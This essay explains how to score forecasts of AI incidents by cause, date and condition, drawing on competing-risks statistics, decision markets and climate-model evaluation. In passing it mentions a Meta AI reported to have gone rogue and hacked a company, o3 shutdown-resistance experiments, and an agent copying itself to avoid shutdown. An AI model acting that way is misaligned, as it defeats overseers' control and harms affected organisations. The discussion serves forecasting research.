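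The log score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, a property that Guan (2021) calls being "local" in *A Proper Scoring Rule for Validation of Competing Risks Models*. The Brier score also depends on how she divided the rest of her probability among things that didn't happen.

The CRPS has the same problem because it adds up Brier scores over dates. To apply it to causes, a statistician draws a curve for each cause, showing the probability that the cause has produced the event by each date. D's curve for an own-goal incident reaches 54% at the end of 2026 and 72% at the end of 2030, while E's reaches 2.4% and 12%. E's curve is low because E doubted the event, doubted the cause and expected a late date, and the gap between the curve and the outcome doesn't separate the three.

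A grader who prefers Brier scores can calculate one for each question. D gets 0.04, 0.01 and 0.56, and E gets 0.36, 0.49 and 0.04. These scores are also proper, and none can exceed 1, which limits the effect of a single overconfident answer. However, they don't add up to the Brier score of the joint forecast.

With many events, a grader can also check timing within each cause. *On the calibration of survival models with competing risks* (2026) divides each cause's curve by its final height, which removes the cause's overall probability and leaves only the timing. If the dates are well calibrated, a tenth of the events from that cause should fall within each tenth of the rescaled curve's height.

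Some statisticians object to separating cause from date. *Smooth semi‐nonparametric (SNP) estimation of the cumulative incidence function* reports two criticisms: a short study reveals little about how often each cause will eventually occur, and it is awkward to reason about dates by assuming a cause that lies in the future. A fixed horizon mostly answers the first criticism, because D and E were forecasting causes only up to 2030. The second matters less to forecasters, who often say things like "if it's misuse, it will be soon."

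### Competing risks

Medical statisticians have long analyzed the cause and date of death together, under the name "competing risks", because a patient who dies of heart disease can't later die of cancer. In *The Loss or the Architecture?*, Alberge, Varoquaux and Abécassis (2026) warn against forecasting each cause separately and treating deaths from other causes as if observation of the patient had merely ended. Each forecast then describes a world without the other causes, so it overstates the risk.

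Suppose each of two independent causes would, on its own, have a 60% chance of producing an incident by 2030. The chance that neither produces one is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so the chance of an incident is 84%. If the causes work equally fast, each has a 42% chance of coming first. An AI safety researcher and a cybersecurity researcher could therefore both be right to forecast 60% for the cause they study, but adding their forecasts would give an impossible 120%.

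AI incidents differ from deaths because one incident doesn't rule out another. A commenter on the forum thread *some global catastrophic risk estimates* made this point about Metaculus's catastrophe questions. A nuclear catastrophe in 2030 and a biological one in 2060 would both count, so the probabilities aren't shares of a single total. Asking about the *first* serious incident, as D and E did, makes the causes mutually exclusive. Alternatively, forecasters can predict a date for each cause and allow several to happen. Jonkers and colleagues extend their censored scores to that case and apply them to two signs of kidney injury in intensive care, where a patient can have both.

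For exclusive causes, Guan's log score is

−ln f_j(t) if the event happens on date t from cause j

−ln(1 − F(t)) if observation ends on date t without an event

Here f_j(t) is the forecast probability of that cause and that date together, and F(t) is the probability of an event from any cause by that date. Guan proves that the score is strictly proper if the end of observation is independent of the cause and the date. The proof shows that forecasters who report anything other than their true beliefs worsen their expected score by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they match.

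The totals for D and E were calculated using this score. The second line shows how censoring affects it. At the end of 2026, the incident hasn't happened. D had given it a 60% chance of happening by then and E 8%, so D's score is 0.92 and E's is 0.08. E is well ahead, but nobody can score their views on the cause yet. If 2030 had also ended without an incident, the scores would have been 1.61 and 0.51, and D's confident view of the cause would have remained untested.

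Alberge, Maladière and colleagues (2024), in *Survival Models*, pick a horizon and ask which cause, if any, had produced an event by then. They then apply the log score, giving extra weight to the cases observers followed so that those stand in for the cases they lost. If observers lose track of 20 out of 100 AI products before the horizon, each product still under observation without an incident counts as 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 products. An incident that happened before any product dropped out counts once. The score is strictly proper if the weights are right and products don't drop out for reasons connected with incidents.

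For a single event that everyone watches until the end of 2030, every weight is 1. The score is then 0.33 for D and 2.12 for E, each the sum of the first two rows of their table. This makes the score convenient for judging the event and its cause without the date. To include the date, a grader has to repeat the score at several horizons. The same paper credits Schoop and colleagues with a proper Brier score for competing risks in 2011.

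These rules are all proper, but they aren't interchangeable. When Alberge, Varoquaux and Abécassis trained neural networks on tables of patient data and on pathology images, the reweighted score produced clearly better forecasts of competing risks than a log score of Guan's type. That result concerns what a network learns from thousands of cases, so it's no reason to prefer one rule for grading two people on one incident. More usefully here, they also found that a popular measure that checks only whether a model ranks cases in the right order showed no measurable difference between the methods. A grader who records only which cause each forecaster thought most likely discards the same kind of information.

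### Choosing the part afterwards

After the 2028 incident, D's admirers could truthfully report that D beat E on the cause, with a score of 0.11 to E's 1.20, and E's admirers could report that E beat D on the date, with 0.22 to D's 1.39. Neither comparison is a fair test if the admirers chose which part to report after they knew the result, since even someone who answers three yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin has a seven in eight chance of getting at least one right.

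The list of causes can also change after the forecast. D might say the forecast had been about "loss of control", a wider category that would have covered more incidents. The length of the list also affects the score. Someone with no idea of the cause who spreads her probability evenly gets 0.69 with two causes and 2.30 with ten. Cause scores are therefore comparable only between forecasters who used the same list.

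### Telling causes apart

All of this scoring requires a judge who can determine what caused the event. If the judges had blamed the 2028 incident on a criminal, D's total would have been 3.91 and E's 1.50, so E would have won.

"A system pursuing its own goal" is a difficult category to judge. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446*, Meta reported in 2026 that one of its AIs "went rogue" and hacked another company. The AI may have had a goal of its own, or it may have been finishing a task for its users by means they would never have approved. The shutdown experiments with o3 were ambiguous in the same way. A definition based on conduct is easier to apply. It could require, for instance, that the system did the harm without being instructed to and kept going after someone told it to stop. But such conduct can have several explanations, so the forecaster gets credit for a vaguer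 mechanism than the one she had in mind.

Some definitions can penalize accurate forecasts. A question on the prediction market Manifold, *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?*, offers date ranges and "never". It requires that the AI's operators could not reasonably have predicted its actions, and it excludes cases where they knew of the risk and ignored it, presumably to separate rogue AI from negligence. But a good public explanation of the mechanism makes the AI's actions more predictable, so a disaster that follows exactly the course a forecaster described might not count.

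Causes can also act together. A criminal might send an AI agent to steal money, and the agent might then copy itself to other machines to avoid being switched off. Another Manifold question, *Which of these disasters will strike the world next?*, resolves half to AI and half to whatever did most of the harm if AI sets off another disaster on the list. Under that rule, D's cause score for a mixed incident would be the average of −ln(0.9) and −ln(0.1), which is 1.20, and E's would be 0.78. E would have the better total score, 1.92 to D's 2.81. The rule is fair if forecasters know it beforehand, because they then do best by reporting the share of the blame they expect each cause to get. A separate "both" category would also work, and would identify the forecasters who foresaw the combination.

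Dropping incidents that nobody can explain can bias the result. Suppose criminals cause half of all incidents and systems with their own goals cause the other half, and investigators can establish the cause in 90% of the first kind and 30% of the second. Criminals would then account for three quarters of the established causes. It is better to make "undetermined by a stated date" one of the answers, so that forecasters have to give it a probability. Where there are many cases, judges can recheck a sample of them. In *Joint modeling of longitudinal and competing-risk data using cumulative incidence functions* (2022), Thomadakis, Meligkotsidou and colleagues use such a sample to correct for wrongly recorded causes.

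### Rees, Pinker and the origin of COVID-19

A well-known bet on a technological disaster ran into this problem. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, had predicted on the website Long Bets that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". The casualties had to fall within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. By bioerror he meant an accident as harmful as an attack. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker bet $400 against him in 2017, arguing among other things that few people want senseless destruction and even fewer could engineer a superbug.

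COVID-19 was far more devastating than the disaster Rees had described, and it came before the deadline. But the bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on where the virus came from. Rees and Pinker conferred in the first week of January 2021, as they explain in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021). Most experts then thought the virus had jumped from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner. The two men agreed at once that they couldn't dismiss a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, so they put off settling. By June they thought they might never settle.

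Rees and Pinker bet on the size, date and cause of a disaster together, so they could not score any part of the bet while the cause was unresolved. With three separate questions, a grader could have scored the size and date that January, because a disease disaster of the stated size had occurred by the deadline.

The evidence now favours Pinker. A WHO panel of 27 experts (2025) concluded that the available evidence suggests a spillover from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) describes virologists as much less divided than the American intelligence agencies, some of which lean towards a laboratory accident with low to moderate confidence. The earliest known cases cluster around a Wuhan market, though nobody has found an infected animal there. In The Spectator's *Wuhan wager*, Ridley, a science writer who knows both men,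 predicted that Rees would probably pay, but thought this would be the wrong result. There seems to be no public record of the bet being settled.

Sharper wording would have helped only a little. Manifold's *did covid19 come from a laboratory* settles some awkward cases in advance. A laboratory worker who caught the virus in the wild while collecting samples wouldn't count as a leak, but one who caught it later from a stored sample would. But Rees and Pinker lacked evidence. China had not given the WHO panel the genetic sequences, details of animals on sale or laboratory safety records that the WHO had requested. After a serious AI incident, the company that built the system might be the only one with the logs, and it could have similar reasons to keep them private. Causes that outsiders can identify without those logs are much safer to forecast.

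Other people have used judges and polls to settle bets on the same question. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* describes a $100,000 bet on the virus's origin, which the two sides argued before judges they had both accepted. The blog's author separately bet that polls of superforecasters would not come to favour a laboratory leak over the following two years, and he won $250,000. He has admitted betting at least as much on people's reluctance to change their minds as on the virus's origin. An agreed panel or poll guarantees a verdict by a known date, but forecasters then do best by predicting the verdict rather than the cause. If D is 90% sure of a cause and expects the judges to get it wrong one time in five, D's best report is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%.

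## How are forecasts scored that hold only under a condition?

The forecaster from early 2024 assumed, without saying so, that companies would keep selling capable AI agents. Suppose she had stated this assumption and given a 70% chance of a mostly AI-run intrusion by the end of 2025, provided that no government banned such sales first. The usual rule is to score a conditional forecast normally if the condition holds and to void it if the condition fails, which means it gets no score whether or not the event happens.

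Metaculus follows this rule for its conditional pairs, which link two yes-or-no questions called the parent and the child. Forecasters give one probability for the child if the answer to the parent is yes, and another if it is no. In an example from Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), the parent was whether Microsoft's search engine, Bing, would have 5% of the market by March 2024. The child was whether Google's owner, Alphabet, would be worth less than $1 trillion by 2025. The site's forecasters gave this a 56% chance if Bing reached 5%, and 44% if it didn't. Only one of these forecasts could be scored, because only one of the two conditions could come true.

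A pair of conditional forecasts can reveal a disagreement about mechanism that separate forecasts of the parent and child would not. Suppose two forecasters both give the parent event 20% and the child event 50%. One thinks the parent matters a great deal and gives the child 90% if the parent happens and 40% if it doesn't, which still averages to 50% (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40%). The other thinks the parent is irrelevant and gives the child 50% in both cases. They would get the same scores on the two separate questions but different scores on the pair, whether or not the parent happens.

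Voiding doesn't give anyone a reason to misreport. Let c be the probability that the condition holds, q the forecaster's belief about the event if it does, and p her report. Under the Brier score,

expected score = c × [(p − q)² + q(1 − q)] + (1 − c) × 0

Her report can't change c, so she still does best by reporting q.

### Conditions that seldom hold

The factor c shrinks the effect of a forecaster's report on her expected penalty. If c is 5%, a forecaster who believes 70% and reports 90% expects to add 0.04 to her penalty when the condition holds, but only 0.002 overall, so she has little reason to think hard about her answer. Graders also learn little, because they can expect to score only two of 40 independent forecasts with conditions this unlikely, and there is a 13% chance that they will score none.

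A forecaster can also use a condition to avoid being scored. If she predicts a disaster by 2030 "unless governments act", some government will almost certainly do something, and she can then say the forecast doesn't count. Graders should therefore also ask for the probability of the condition, which they can always score. Under the log score, the penalty for the condition and the penalty for the event given the condition add up to the penalty for both together, just as the parts of D's and E's forecasts did. If the forecaster from early 2024 had given "no ban" a probability of 90% and a government had then banned agents, her penalty would have been 2.30, even though her forecast of the intrusion was void.

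Other people also need that probability for planning. If the chance of an intrusion is 70% without a ban and 20% with one, and a ban has a 10% chance, the overall chance is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 20% = 65%. Metaculus has since extended its pairs so that forecasters can give a full probability distribution in each branch, which a grader needs to score timing under a condition.

### When the forecast affects the condition

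The report can sometimes change c. People who forecast the effects of AI policy, for example, often hope to influence that policy. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most work on scoring rules assumes that a forecast has no effect on what it predicts, an assumption McCarthy stated outright in 1956.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed using conditional forecasts to make decisions. In his "decision market", experts forecast the result of each option, the decision maker picks the option with the best forecast, and the forecasts for the other options are void. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) shows how an expert could exploit this. A manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives A 60% and B 80%, and it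 pays experts for improving these forecasts. One expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If she honestly raises A's forecast to 70%, the manager still hires B, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved B's forecast. If she also pushes B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A and she is paid for improving A's forecast. She loses nothing by lying about B because that forecast is void.

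Othman and Sandholm had already proved that no scoring rule can make experts honest in such a market if the decision maker always picks the favourite. Chen and colleagues extended this result. They proved that a decision market can be strictly proper if and only if every option keeps some chance of selection. If an option has no chance, two experts who disagree only about that option expect the same score from any given report, so no rule can give both of them a reason to be honest. If every option has some chance, the decision maker can divide each score by the probability of the option actually taken. Writing d for an option's probability and s for the expert's expected score on it,

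expected score = sum over options of d × (s ÷ d) = sum over options of s

The probabilities cancel, so the expert gains nothing by steering the choice. Suppose the manager hires the favourite 90% of the time and the other developer 10% of the time, and pays for improvements in the Brier score. The expert's expected payments are then as follows:

| Her forecast for B | Manager always hires the favourite | Manager hires at random, 90% to 10%, and divides the scores |
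|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 0 | 0.0100 |
| 65% (false) | 0.0100 | −0.0125 |

This guarantee covers only one forecast at a time, so an expert who plans to return to the market could still mislead the others and profit from their mistakes later.

To keep the guarantee, the manager also has to multiply an option's scores by 100 if it has a 1% chance of being chosen, and the worst possible loss grows without limit as that chance approaches zero. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) adds that the decision maker sometimes has to take an option that the forecasts suggest is worse. A manager might accept that for one hire, but a government deciding whether to halt AI development almost certainly wouldn't.

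Less demanding alternatives achieve less. In later work, Chen, Kash and Ruberry show that a decision maker can get an honest recommendation from a single expert, but a recommendation contains no probabilities for a grader to score. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) shows that, under certain technical conditions, the random choice is unnecessary if all the experts report at the same time. No expert then knows which option will be chosen, so each has to take every forecast seriously. For a panel advising a government on AI, sealed forecasts are a far more realistic safeguard than a random choice.

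A forecast can also change the event it predicts. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a prediction a fixed point if the expert still believes it after making it. They prove that the prediction with the best expected score generally isn't a fixed point. Suppose the probability that two AI companies rush out unsafe models is 20% plus half the probability that a famous forecaster announces. The only figure she can announce and still believe is 40%, which gives her an expected Brier score of 0.24 (lower is better). She would do better to announce 0%, even though she knows it is wrong, because the true probability would then be 20% and her expected score would be 0.20.

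In simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues, the error was often larger than 5 to 10%. They show that special scoring rules can bring the best report very close to a fixed point if the question is yes-or-no and the expert's influence is limited. This is impossible with more than two outcomes, which is a problem for forecasts spread over many dates. But few AI forecasters have nearly as much influence as in this example, so the ordinary rules are probably good enough for most of them.

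Even an honest conditional forecast doesn't show what the condition would cause. *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw* uses the example of vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels die less often, but they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke. Similarly, governments might slow AI development only if progress were alarmingly fast. A forecaster could therefore expect AI to automate coding sooner in a world where they do, without thinking that the slowdown would speed AI up.

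### Old climate models and wrong emissions

Climate scientists have found a rule that discards fewer forecasts than voiding does. A climate model calculates warming from assumed emissions, so its projection is conditional on those emissions. Nobody guesses future emissions exactly, so a strict grader would have to void nearly every old projection. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, instead corrected for the difference between assumed and actual emissions.

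They judged 17 projections of global temperature, the earliest from 1970, against observations up to 2017. One test compared warming over time. The other compared warming per unit of forcing, which is the extra heating, in watts per square metre, from greenhouse gases and other influences. To put the result in familiar units, they scaled it to a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds about 3.7 watts per square metre:

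implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observed warming over time, and 14 were consistent with observed warming per unit of forcing. A projection counted as consistent if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projection and observation included zero.

The individual results are more informative than the totals. In the table below, a skill score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the forecast did no better than predicting no change.

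| Projection | Assumed forcing | Skill, warming over time | Skill, warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen 1988, Scenario A | Grew 97% faster than in reality | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario B | Grew 27% faster | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Intergovernmental panel's first report, 1990 | Grew 55% faster | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario C | Roughly constant after 2000 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
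| Mitchell 1970 | Carbon dioxide only | 0.91 | 0.41 |

James Hansen called Scenario B perhaps the most plausible of his three scenarios, but it overestimated warming by about 54%. Much of the error came from expecting too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. His model of how the climate responds to such gases held up well. Defenders of an AI forecast that got the timing wrong would like to show that its mechanism similarly held up.

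The correction also showed that one projection had been right for the wrong reasons. Five projections failed on warming over time but passed on warming per unit of forcing, while Mitchell's did the reverse. Like several others from the 1970s, it seems to have ignored the time the oceans take to absorb heat, which exaggerates warming. It also left out every gas except carbon dioxide, which understates the forcing, and the two errors cancelled out. Correcting for emissions changed which projections passed, but average skill across the 17 projections was 0.69 on both tests.

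The method fails for Scenario C, which came from the same model as the other two scenarios but assumed that forcing would level off after 2000. Temperatures respond slowly, so some warming continues after forcing stops rising, and the ratio of warming to forcing comes out too high. The correction is reliable only if the assumed inputs are reasonably close to the real ones.

Hausfather and colleagues excuse climate modellers for getting emissions wrong because emissions depend on human behaviour, technology and economic growth. Modellers often publish a range of scenarios instead of predicting emissions, whereas an AI forecaster who publishes one date has not given a range of scenarios.

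### Computing power instead of a date

She could, however, restate the date as a delay after some input or capability reaches a given level. Take an invented forecast from the start of 2025, which gives a 70% chance that an AI agent will carry out a serious intrusion with no human help by the end of 2027. The forecaster's reasoning is that companies will soon train a model with ten times as much computing power as any before it, and that such a model will be good enough. She could split this into two forecasts:

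- There is an 85% chance that a company will announce a model of that size by the end of 2026.
- There is an 80% chance that an unaided intrusion will happen within a year after the first such announcement, if one comes by the end of 2028.

Multiplying the two gives 68%. The small chance that the model is late and the intrusion still happens by the end of 2027 brings the total to about 70%. Here are the Brier scores in three possible worlds:

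| What happens | Intrusion by the end of 2027 (70%) | Large model by the end of 2026 (85%) | Intrusion within a year of the model (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in March 2028, intrusion in November 2028 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| Model in January 2026, intrusion in September 2027 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Neither by the end of 2028 | 0.49 | 0.72 | Void |

If the model comes in March 2028, the original forecast fails, but only because she was wrong about how quickly companies would build bigger models. If it comes in January 2026, the original forecast succeeds because two errors cancelled out, as in Mitchell's projection. She expected the model to come later than it did and the intrusion to follow it sooner than it did.

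The criteria also have to cover an intrusion that happens before anyone announces the large model. This is quite likely, because better algorithms let companies get the same ability from less computing power. It would be better to count the forecast as wrong than to void it, because she overestimated the computing power an intrusion would need. Voiding it would hide that she expected the intrusion later than it came.

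The threshold can be a capability instead of an amount of computing power, which has the advantage of accounting for better algorithms. But if the capability is too close to the event, the forecast predicts almost nothing. With "within a year of agents being able to carry out intrusions unaided", the only open question is whether somebody will use them. A good threshold is one people can measure without waiting for the event, such as the length of the coding tasks a model can complete.

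Restating the forecast in this way doesn't excuse the missed date. A hospital that needs to replace its computers before the first such attack has to know when the large model will arrive, and the forecast about delays doesn't give that date. The growth of the input may also be part of the mechanism. Over a few decades, warming has little effect on how much people emit, so climate modellers can reasonably treat emissions as an outside input. But a grader who corrected *AI 2027* for the actual speed of AI research would remove the feedback loop that the scenario was mainly about.

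### "As fast as is technically feasible"

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues clarified that their forecasts are conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. Lifland and colleagues also thought a conditional forecast was more informative than trying to guess how likely various slowdowns are.

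The published dates assume no slowdown, so readers can't take them as predictions of what will happen. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is November 2027, which means a 50% chance by that date if there is no slowdown. Suppose a reader who trusts that median thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown before then, and only a 10% chance of an automated coder by that date if the slowdown happens. The reader's overall probability should be 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%.

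The condition is also hard to apply. Companies wait for power connections, run safety tests and compete for funding, so AI never develops exactly as fast as it could. A strict reading would therefore make the forecasts void already, while a loose one would let the forecasters blame almost any delay on somebody's caution. They could prevent this by listing now the events that would count as a slowdown, such as a legal limit on the size of training runs or a pause of at least three months by a leading company. They would also need to name someone else to decide whether those events had happened. This matters especially because the same group publishes proposals for slowing AI development, and if it persuades a government, its forecasts will be void.

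If a slowdown comes, voiding the forecasts would discard the evidence from the years before it. A grader could instead score them up to the day it starts, as medical studies do with patients who leave early. If it started at the end of November 2027 and no automated coder existed, Kokotajlo would have a log score of about 0.7, where lower is better. Lifland gives 10% to a date before June 2027 and 50% to one before January 2030, so his probability for the end of November 2027 is perhaps 17%, which gives him a score of about 0.19. But such scores are proper only if observation ends for reasons unrelated to the event's date, and governments are most likely to step in when an automated coder looks close. If officials acted a month before the coder would have arrived, Kokotajlo would score worse than Lifland even though his forecast was nearly right.

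The method that Hausfather and colleagues used avoids this problem. A grader could keep a copy of the August 2026 forecasting model, feed in the computing power that companies actually had during the slowdown, and compare the results with events. The simplest version of the forecast shows what this could test. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and Kokotajlo's estimates for it are:

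| Quantity | Kokotajlo's median estimate |
|---|---|
| Uplift now | 2 |
| Time for (uplift − 1) to double | 5 months |
| Uplift when an automated coder arrives | 20 |

For uplift to reach 20, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. A slowdown would mostly lengthen the doubling time. It has no obvious effect on the uplift at which a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, so a grader could still check the figure of 20 after a slowdown.

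Nobody can currently measure uplift well enough for this. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4, which Lifland and colleagues suspect is an overestimate by the staff. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, raising the starting uplift from 1.04 to 4 moves the forecast for the automated coder from spring 2030 to September 2027.

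### Finding conditions that matter

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute looked for conditions more systematically. To find which nearer events would most change people's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, they interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked each for events that were at least 10% likely and would shift that estimate considerably. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events, with a branch for each outcome and an updated probability at the end of each branch.

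The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the researchers used their answers to help draw up a shortlist. The same forecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. They estimated how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened.

The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to reduce her uncertainty. They measured uncertainty as entropy, in which a probability x counts for

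H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

Suppose a forecaster gives a disaster a 20% chance, which she would raise to 50% if a certain warning sign appeared and lower to 10% if it didn't. She gives the sign a 25% chance of appearing. Her uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 0.72 bits now, and she expects it to be 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.47 = 0.60 bits once she knows whether the sign appeared. Finding out would therefore reduce her uncertainty by 0.12 bits on average, or 17%. The expected reduction is very small for a sign that would change her mind completely but almost certainly won't appear.

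Most of the real questions were worth much less than this. The best one with a 2030 deadline would remove, on average, 3.55% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. It asks whether AI systems will shut many people in some country out of ordinary life, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year. On average, a "yes" would multiply the superforecasters' probability of extinction by 13.4 and the experts' by 1.9, but the superforecasters started from 0.25% and the experts from 16.8%. One respondent with a strong opinion contributed a lot to the question's high ranking.

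The questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting sites (p = .025). For questions about 2050 to 2070 the ratio was eleven, but that result wasn't statistically significant. The comparison probably overstates the advantage of the questions from the interviews. The superforecasters who rated the questions had already helped to pick most of the interview questions from a list of 75, whereas the researchers had chosen the questions from forecasting sites mainly for their popularity.

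The value of information also measures only what forecasters expect to learn. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) turns four of the indicators into conditional pairs with the extinction question, but the series doesn't end until July 2100. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking earlier, from 2030 onwards, whether forecasters change their estimates by as much as they said they would. A forecaster who said that a warning sign would multiply her estimate by 13, but hardly changes it when the sign appears, needs to explain what else she has learned since, or admit that she never relied on the mechanism she described.

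Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) made a similar check using market prices in *CruxBench*. They asked eight AI models to propose an indicator for each of 293 questions on Polymarket, a prediction market, and compared the average price in the 24 hours before and after each indicator's answer became known. They could see only the branch that happened, so they couldn't work out the value of any single indicator, but averaging over many indicators recovers their average value. In the example of the warning sign, the size of the update, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0.32 if the sign appears and 0.05 if it doesn't. Weighting these by their probabilities, 25% and 75%, gives 0.12 again.

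An indicator that nobody could resolve scored zero, so models couldn't benefit from vague proposals. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored only slightly higher than a baseline that used random times, and the weaker models did not score significantly higher than that baseline. An indicator can sound highly relevant to a forecast and still barely move the market when it resolves.

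## What do forecasting tournaments and expert panels do about timing?

Forecasting tournaments mostly avoid arguments about missed dates by including a deadline in each question. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the Good Judgment Project from 2011 to 2015, as part of a tournament organised by an American intelligence research agency. Volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a certain leader losing office before 1 January. Most questions closed within a year, and forecasters could change their answers at any time. The project gave each day's forecast a Brier score and averaged the scores over the days the question was open.

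Averaging scores over days rewards forecasters for being right early. Suppose a question stays open for ten months and the event happens at the end. A forecaster who says 20% for eight months and 90% for the last two scores 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.51. Someone who says 60% throughout gets a better score, 0.16, although she was much less sure on the last day. Metaculus also weights each forecast by how long it stood.

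Other questions in the project offered ordered ranges, such as "before April", "April to June", "July to September" and "not before October". The project used a ranked score for these, which penalized being one range off less than being two ranges off. But the last range covers both an event that happens in October and one that never happens.

Metaculus lets forecasters draw a probability curve over a range of dates. Its older questions had closed ends, so forecasters who expected the event after the last date, or never, could not say so. Newer questions can have open ends, which let forecasters put probability before the first date or after the last one. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) covers the start of 2030 to the start of 2070. At one point its 17 forecasters together gave 26.5% to a date before that range and 7.3% to a date after it, with a median of December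 2035.

Open-ended ranges let forecasters answer honestly when they expect a date outside the range, but the format doesn't record how far outside. On that question, a solution in 2026 and one in 2029 count as the same answer. The criteria also require the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so the question can stay open long after AI has solved one of the problems.

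### Similar answers for different deadlines

All these formats assume that forecasters take the deadline into account, but many don't. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner describe a test that Mellers ran at the suggestion of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. She asked forecasters how likely Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria was to fall within three months or within six.

| Forecasters | Within three months | Within six months | Implied chance in the second three months, if it survives the first |
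|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 41% | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 11% |

The last column is the hazard rate for the second period, meaning the chance that Assad falls in that period if he survives the first. For ordinary forecasters it is (41 − 40) ÷ (100 − 40), or about 2%. This implies that a government with a 40% chance of falling in the first three months would be almost safe for the next three, which is implausible. They more likely judged how shaky Assad looked and gave about the same number whatever the deadline. The superforecasters' answers are at least plausible, since a constant risk of 15% per quarter would give 28% over six months. Assad fell in December 2024, roughly a decade after the forecasts.

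A forecaster who ignores the deadline tends to give probabilities that are too high for short deadlines and too low for long ones. A grader also can't learn much from her answers about when she expects the event. If she gives a 40% chance that it happens by 2027, the grader can't infer that she would have given a much higher chance for 2035, and a miss in 2027 may be due more to the organiser's choice of year than to her view of AI.

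Showing people several deadlines at once helps them to be consistent, as in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. In one LEAP question, which the institute quotes in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, respondents give the probability that AI will solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. Someone who sees all three years is unlikely to give the same number for each, which makes the answers coherent, though not necessarily accurate.

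Surveys of AI researchers use a similar method. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement.

The wording of the question can matter far more than the curve. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers on when unaided machines would outperform humans at every task, and when all human occupations would become fully automatable. The combined forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for the tasks and 2116 for the occupations. Machines that do every task better could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to defend. A similar survey one year earlier had also put the date for tasks at 2060 instead of 2047. Dates this unstable are a poor record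 of what researchers believe about timing, and a grader scoring one of them should at least check how the same people answered the other question.

### What happens to the reasons

Almost no tournament scores the reasons forecasters give. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that researchers for LEAP, a panel of 339 experts along with superforecasters and members of the public, analysed 1.7 million words of explanation to find the reasons behind fast and slow forecasts. They use the explanations to describe the disagreement and don't score forecasters on the mechanisms they propose.

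The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is a partial exception. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages, with rewards for accurate predictions and for persuasive explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Rewarding such explanations is an easy way to value reasoning without deciding what caused an event. However, it doesn't score the mechanism, because a mistaken explanation can also move others towards the right number.

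A forecast date doesn't show how much the forecaster thinks the event would matter. In February 2026, a LEAP question asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reported that many of those who gave early dates thought the win wouldn't mean much. The human score dated from 2024, many questions were about weather, sport and finance, where access to data matters more than judgement, and the organisers tested several AI systems every two weeks, so one might pass by luck. Many news readers who saw only the dates would conclude that superforecasters were the most impressed by AI.

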